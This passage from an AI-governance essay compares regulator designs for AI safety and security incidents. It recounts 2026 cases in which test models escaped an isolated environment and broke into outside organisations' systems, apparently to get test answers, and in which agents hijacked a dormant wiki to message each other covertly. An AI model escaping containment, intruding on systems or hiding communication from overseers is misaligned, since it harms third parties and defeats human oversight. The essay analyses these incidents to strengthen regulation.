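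Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ. For example, Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. Ord, one of the writers Hatz reviews, concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful systems, because the key ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind. This lesson depends on espionage and competition, so it can hold even though software differs from uranium.

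AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. This objection applies most strongly to treaties that try to stop a technology from spreading, and less to a comparison of domestic regulators. Even in that comparison, the physical differences between reactors and AI matter, because a nuclear inspector knows where the reactor is and can expect it to stay there, in much the same form, for decades.

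Ortega groups nuclear power, aviation, some biological research and frontier AI together because the worst events in each could kill thousands of people within months. But equally severe harms do not require the same institutions. For example, a dam failure can also kill thousands, but it would not make sense to regulate dams like airlines.

Küsters prefers the comparison with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as passenger flights. The comparison suits the July incidents, which also happened in tests. But people notice when an aircraft crashes, whereas a break-in by an AI model can go unnoticed. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and the two that the company had managed to contact had noticed nothing. Aviation regulators also learn from millions of flights by a few types of aircraft, whereas a developer may replace a model before there have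 been enough incidents to count.

These differences weaken lessons about machinery, such as how often to inspect it, more than lessons about regulatory agencies. For example, officials regulating AI could be as busy with other work as the FAA's leaders were before September 2001.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models being tested for hacking ability had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in five days earlier, without knowing who was responsible. It had also told law enforcement agencies, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

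Accounts differ on when OpenAI noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI (2026) stated that its own security team had discovered it. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company noticed it only after someone had notified the FBI. In a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing because they were concerned that it had apparently failed to catch the activity in real time.

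OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. It found six in which a Claude model had entered another organisation's real systems, with three organisations affected in total. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. An inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. A regulator therefore can't rely on spot checks, and needs access to the full records and software to search them.

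OpenAI agents also took over a disused German wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there, passing messages to each other. Outside researchers found them, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it misalignment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European code of practice sets reporting deadlines for cybersecurity breaches and for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so neither deadline clearly applied. OpenAI did file a report, but the European Commission would not say when it received it. According to PYMNTS, the company said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour.

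### The European response

Officials quoted by Foo (2026) said both companies told the Commission about the hacking incidents before they told the public. The European Parliament apparently had no advance notice. Benifei, its lead member on AI, complained, "We learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web).

The companies had volunteered some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On 9 October it also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web explained that refusing a formal request or blocking an evaluation can bring a fine by itself, which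 gives companies good reason to answer.

On 6 December, 138 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The AI Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and its duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. Küsters therefore thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption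 may apply differently to Anthropic, which had released at least one of its three models by the time it disclosed the incidents, although the test may have taken place before the release.

### One incident to compare the designs

Suppose that on a Monday an unreleased model gets out of a hacking test and into the computers of a company that supplies hospitals. The supplier notices an intruder on Tuesday and calls the police. On Friday the developer traces the activity to its own test. Assume that the law covers internal tests and requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. Without those rules, the regulator might not hear about the incident under any of the three designs.

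The police know about the break-in three days before the developer does. Merging AI regulators would not shorten that gap, but requiring the police to pass on suspected AI intrusions might. California's Office of Emergency Services may also be late to hear about the most urgent incidents. Developers normally report to that office, but when lives are at imminent risk they must tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police or public safety agency (Mayer Brown, 2025).

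### A joint regulator with its own threat analysts

The developer reports the incident to one office on Saturday and doesn't have to say whether it was an accident or an attack. The regulator's safety staff and threat analysts examine the same records to work out whether the model acted by itself or someone steered it, perhaps through a stolen employee account. They can decide without waiting for another agency.

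The weakness is that when the FBI is already following a group that targets the developer, the analysts will hear about it only if the FBI tells them. The FAA's intelligence unit had this problem in 2001.

The same office can order the developer to halt the model on Saturday. The order may not be needed, since developers have acted on their own before. OpenAI deactivated its prototype, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. The power matters more when the model is already on sale and stopping it would cost the developer money. Japan's nuclear regulator, for example, kept a power company from restarting reactors until the company had fixed its security.

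The regulator then investigates. If its own inspectors had approved the test environment in the spring, they would have a reason to blame the developer. Aviation avoids this conflict by giving investigations to a separate board, which was free to criticise the FAA's helicopter route after the Washington collision. An AI regulator could also need a separate investigator, even if it handled every other function.

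The regulator can publish a summary and put the technical details in a secret annex. However, officials who handle both may withhold too much, as they did over the uranium leak at Erwin. Information can also move slowly within the regulator. For example, staff at Japan's nuclear regulator were slow to tell its commissioners about the borrowed identity card.

### A joint regulator that relies on intelligence agencies

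Most joint nuclear regulators use this design, and Britain divides aviation security in a similar way. The developer still reports to one office on Saturday, but the regulator asks an intelligence agency whether a foreign government or criminal group was behind the incident.

Suppose the answer takes ten days because the agency has to protect a source. If the regulator must know the cause before it acts, the model could keep running for those ten days. The wait does less damage if the law lets the regulator halt a model without knowing the cause, in line with the "cause agnostic" advice of European nuclear regulators.

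The regulator leads the investigation, and the police take over any criminal case. Publication is harder because the model may have escaped through a flaw in widely used software. The regulator would want the software's maker to fix the flaw, but the agency could have the same conflict of interest as the NSA. The regulator therefore needs the right to warn the maker without the agency's consent.

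Both the regulator's design and the reporting law affect what the public learns. California's statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires officials to consider trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security before they share a report. Even legislators may receive redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025).

The European AI Office is close to this design, since it handles both safety and security but depends on national governments for intelligence. Its response has been slow, but the design is probably not the main reason, because separate European offices for safety and security would have faced the same research exemption and the same wait for enforcement powers.

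### Two regulators with a duty to consult

If accidents go to one office and attacks to another, the developer has to classify an incident before reporting it, which is not easy. Anthropic considered its incidents closer to a failure of the testing arrangements than a failure of alignment, while Hugging Face told the police about an intrusion. In the hospital supplier's case, the developer could honestly report an accident to the safety regulator while the police told the security regulator about an attack. The two offices might not realise for several days that the reports concerned the same event.

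A shared reporting address would solve most of that problem cheaply. But the two regulators may still disagree about which of them should handle an incident. The security regulator may say that there was no human attacker, and the safety regulator may say that break-ins are outside its remit. A duty to consult would make them discuss the question but would not settle it.

Delay could do the most harm when the regulators disagree about halting the model. Suppose the safety regulator wants to stop it at once, while the security regulator wants to watch it for two days to learn which other systems it has reached. Two days was long enough for OpenAI's model to rebuild its message board. American law leaves most disputes between the TSA and the FAA similarly unsettled. One solution is a law that lets either regulator order a 72-hour halt alone and names the official who decides what happens afterwards.

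Both regulators then investigate, which takes more of the developer's time but gives the public a second opinion. The investigations of TWA flight 800 had this advantage, but the two agencies also competed for access to witnesses. An AI law should therefore give both regulators copies of the developer's records from the start.

The safety regulator can publish its findings on its own, unless the duty to consult gives the security regulator a way to delay publication. Developers' staff may also admit mistakes more readily to a body that cannot punish them, as American pilots did once their reports went to NASA. The European Commission tries to encourage frank reports to a single office by making clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

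### The cost of reorganising

After the July incidents, Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) noted a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models. The chief executive of Google DeepMind also called for a dedicated oversight body. Setting up any new body takes specialists' time away from testing models.

Suppose two agencies with 100 specialists between them merge, and the merger takes up a fifth of the specialists' time for 18 months. They lose 30 person-years of work. If the merged agency is then 10 per cent more productive, it gains ten person-years a year and recovers the loss in three years, four and a half years after the merger began. By then, developers will have replaced their models many times.

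The effort needed to combine safety and security regulation has varied in Britain. The nuclear regulator took ten years to align its security principles with its safety principles, whereas the transfer of aviation security was simpler because the staff moved with their work largely unchanged.

The cheapest design therefore depends on which agencies a country already has. Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office already combine safety and security work, so splitting either body would mean paying for a reorganisation that left the work less coordinated. A country with no existing agencies can create a single regulator without a merger. If two capable agencies already exist, they could set up a shared reporting address and a joint testing team within months, and merge later if that didn't work.

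In the table, "evidence" marks a judgement supported by experience in another sector, "argument" marks one based on reasoning alone, and "open" marks a question that neither experience nor reasoning settles.

| Function | Joint regulator with its own threat analysts | Joint regulator that relies on intelligence agencies | Two regulators with a duty to consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Other agencies may not share what they know (evidence) | Better informed, and the usual choice in nuclear power (evidence); answers may come late (argument) | The security regulator may know more than the safety regulator (argument) |
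| Rule-making | One body can weigh conflicting requirements, but may still overlook them (evidence) | The same (evidence) | Developers may receive conflicting rules (evidence) |
| Permission to release a model | One decision (argument) | One decision, which may have to wait for intelligence (argument) | Disputes may have no clear end (evidence) |
| Testing and inspection | One test covers accidents and misuse (argument) | The same (argument) | A second check, but whether it would find different faults is open |
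| Halting a model | One body can act on both safety and security findings (evidence) | Fast if the regulator can act before it knows the cause (argument) | Slow unless either regulator can order a temporary halt (argument) |
| Incident investigation | Needs an outside check on the regulator's own decisions (evidence) | The same (evidence) | Two explanations can compete, but one side may withhold evidence (evidence) |
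| Publication | Secrecy may spread to safety work, though internal barriers can prevent it (evidence) | An intelligence agency may also press for delay (argument) | Whether this would make more information public is open |
| Emergency response | One contact for police and victims (argument) | One contact, with intelligence from outside (argument) | Needs a shared contact to avoid parallel responses (argument) |
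| Reorganisation | Highest cost, because the regulator must also build an intelligence staff (argument) | Low if safety and security staff already work together (argument) | Low if both agencies already exist (argument) |
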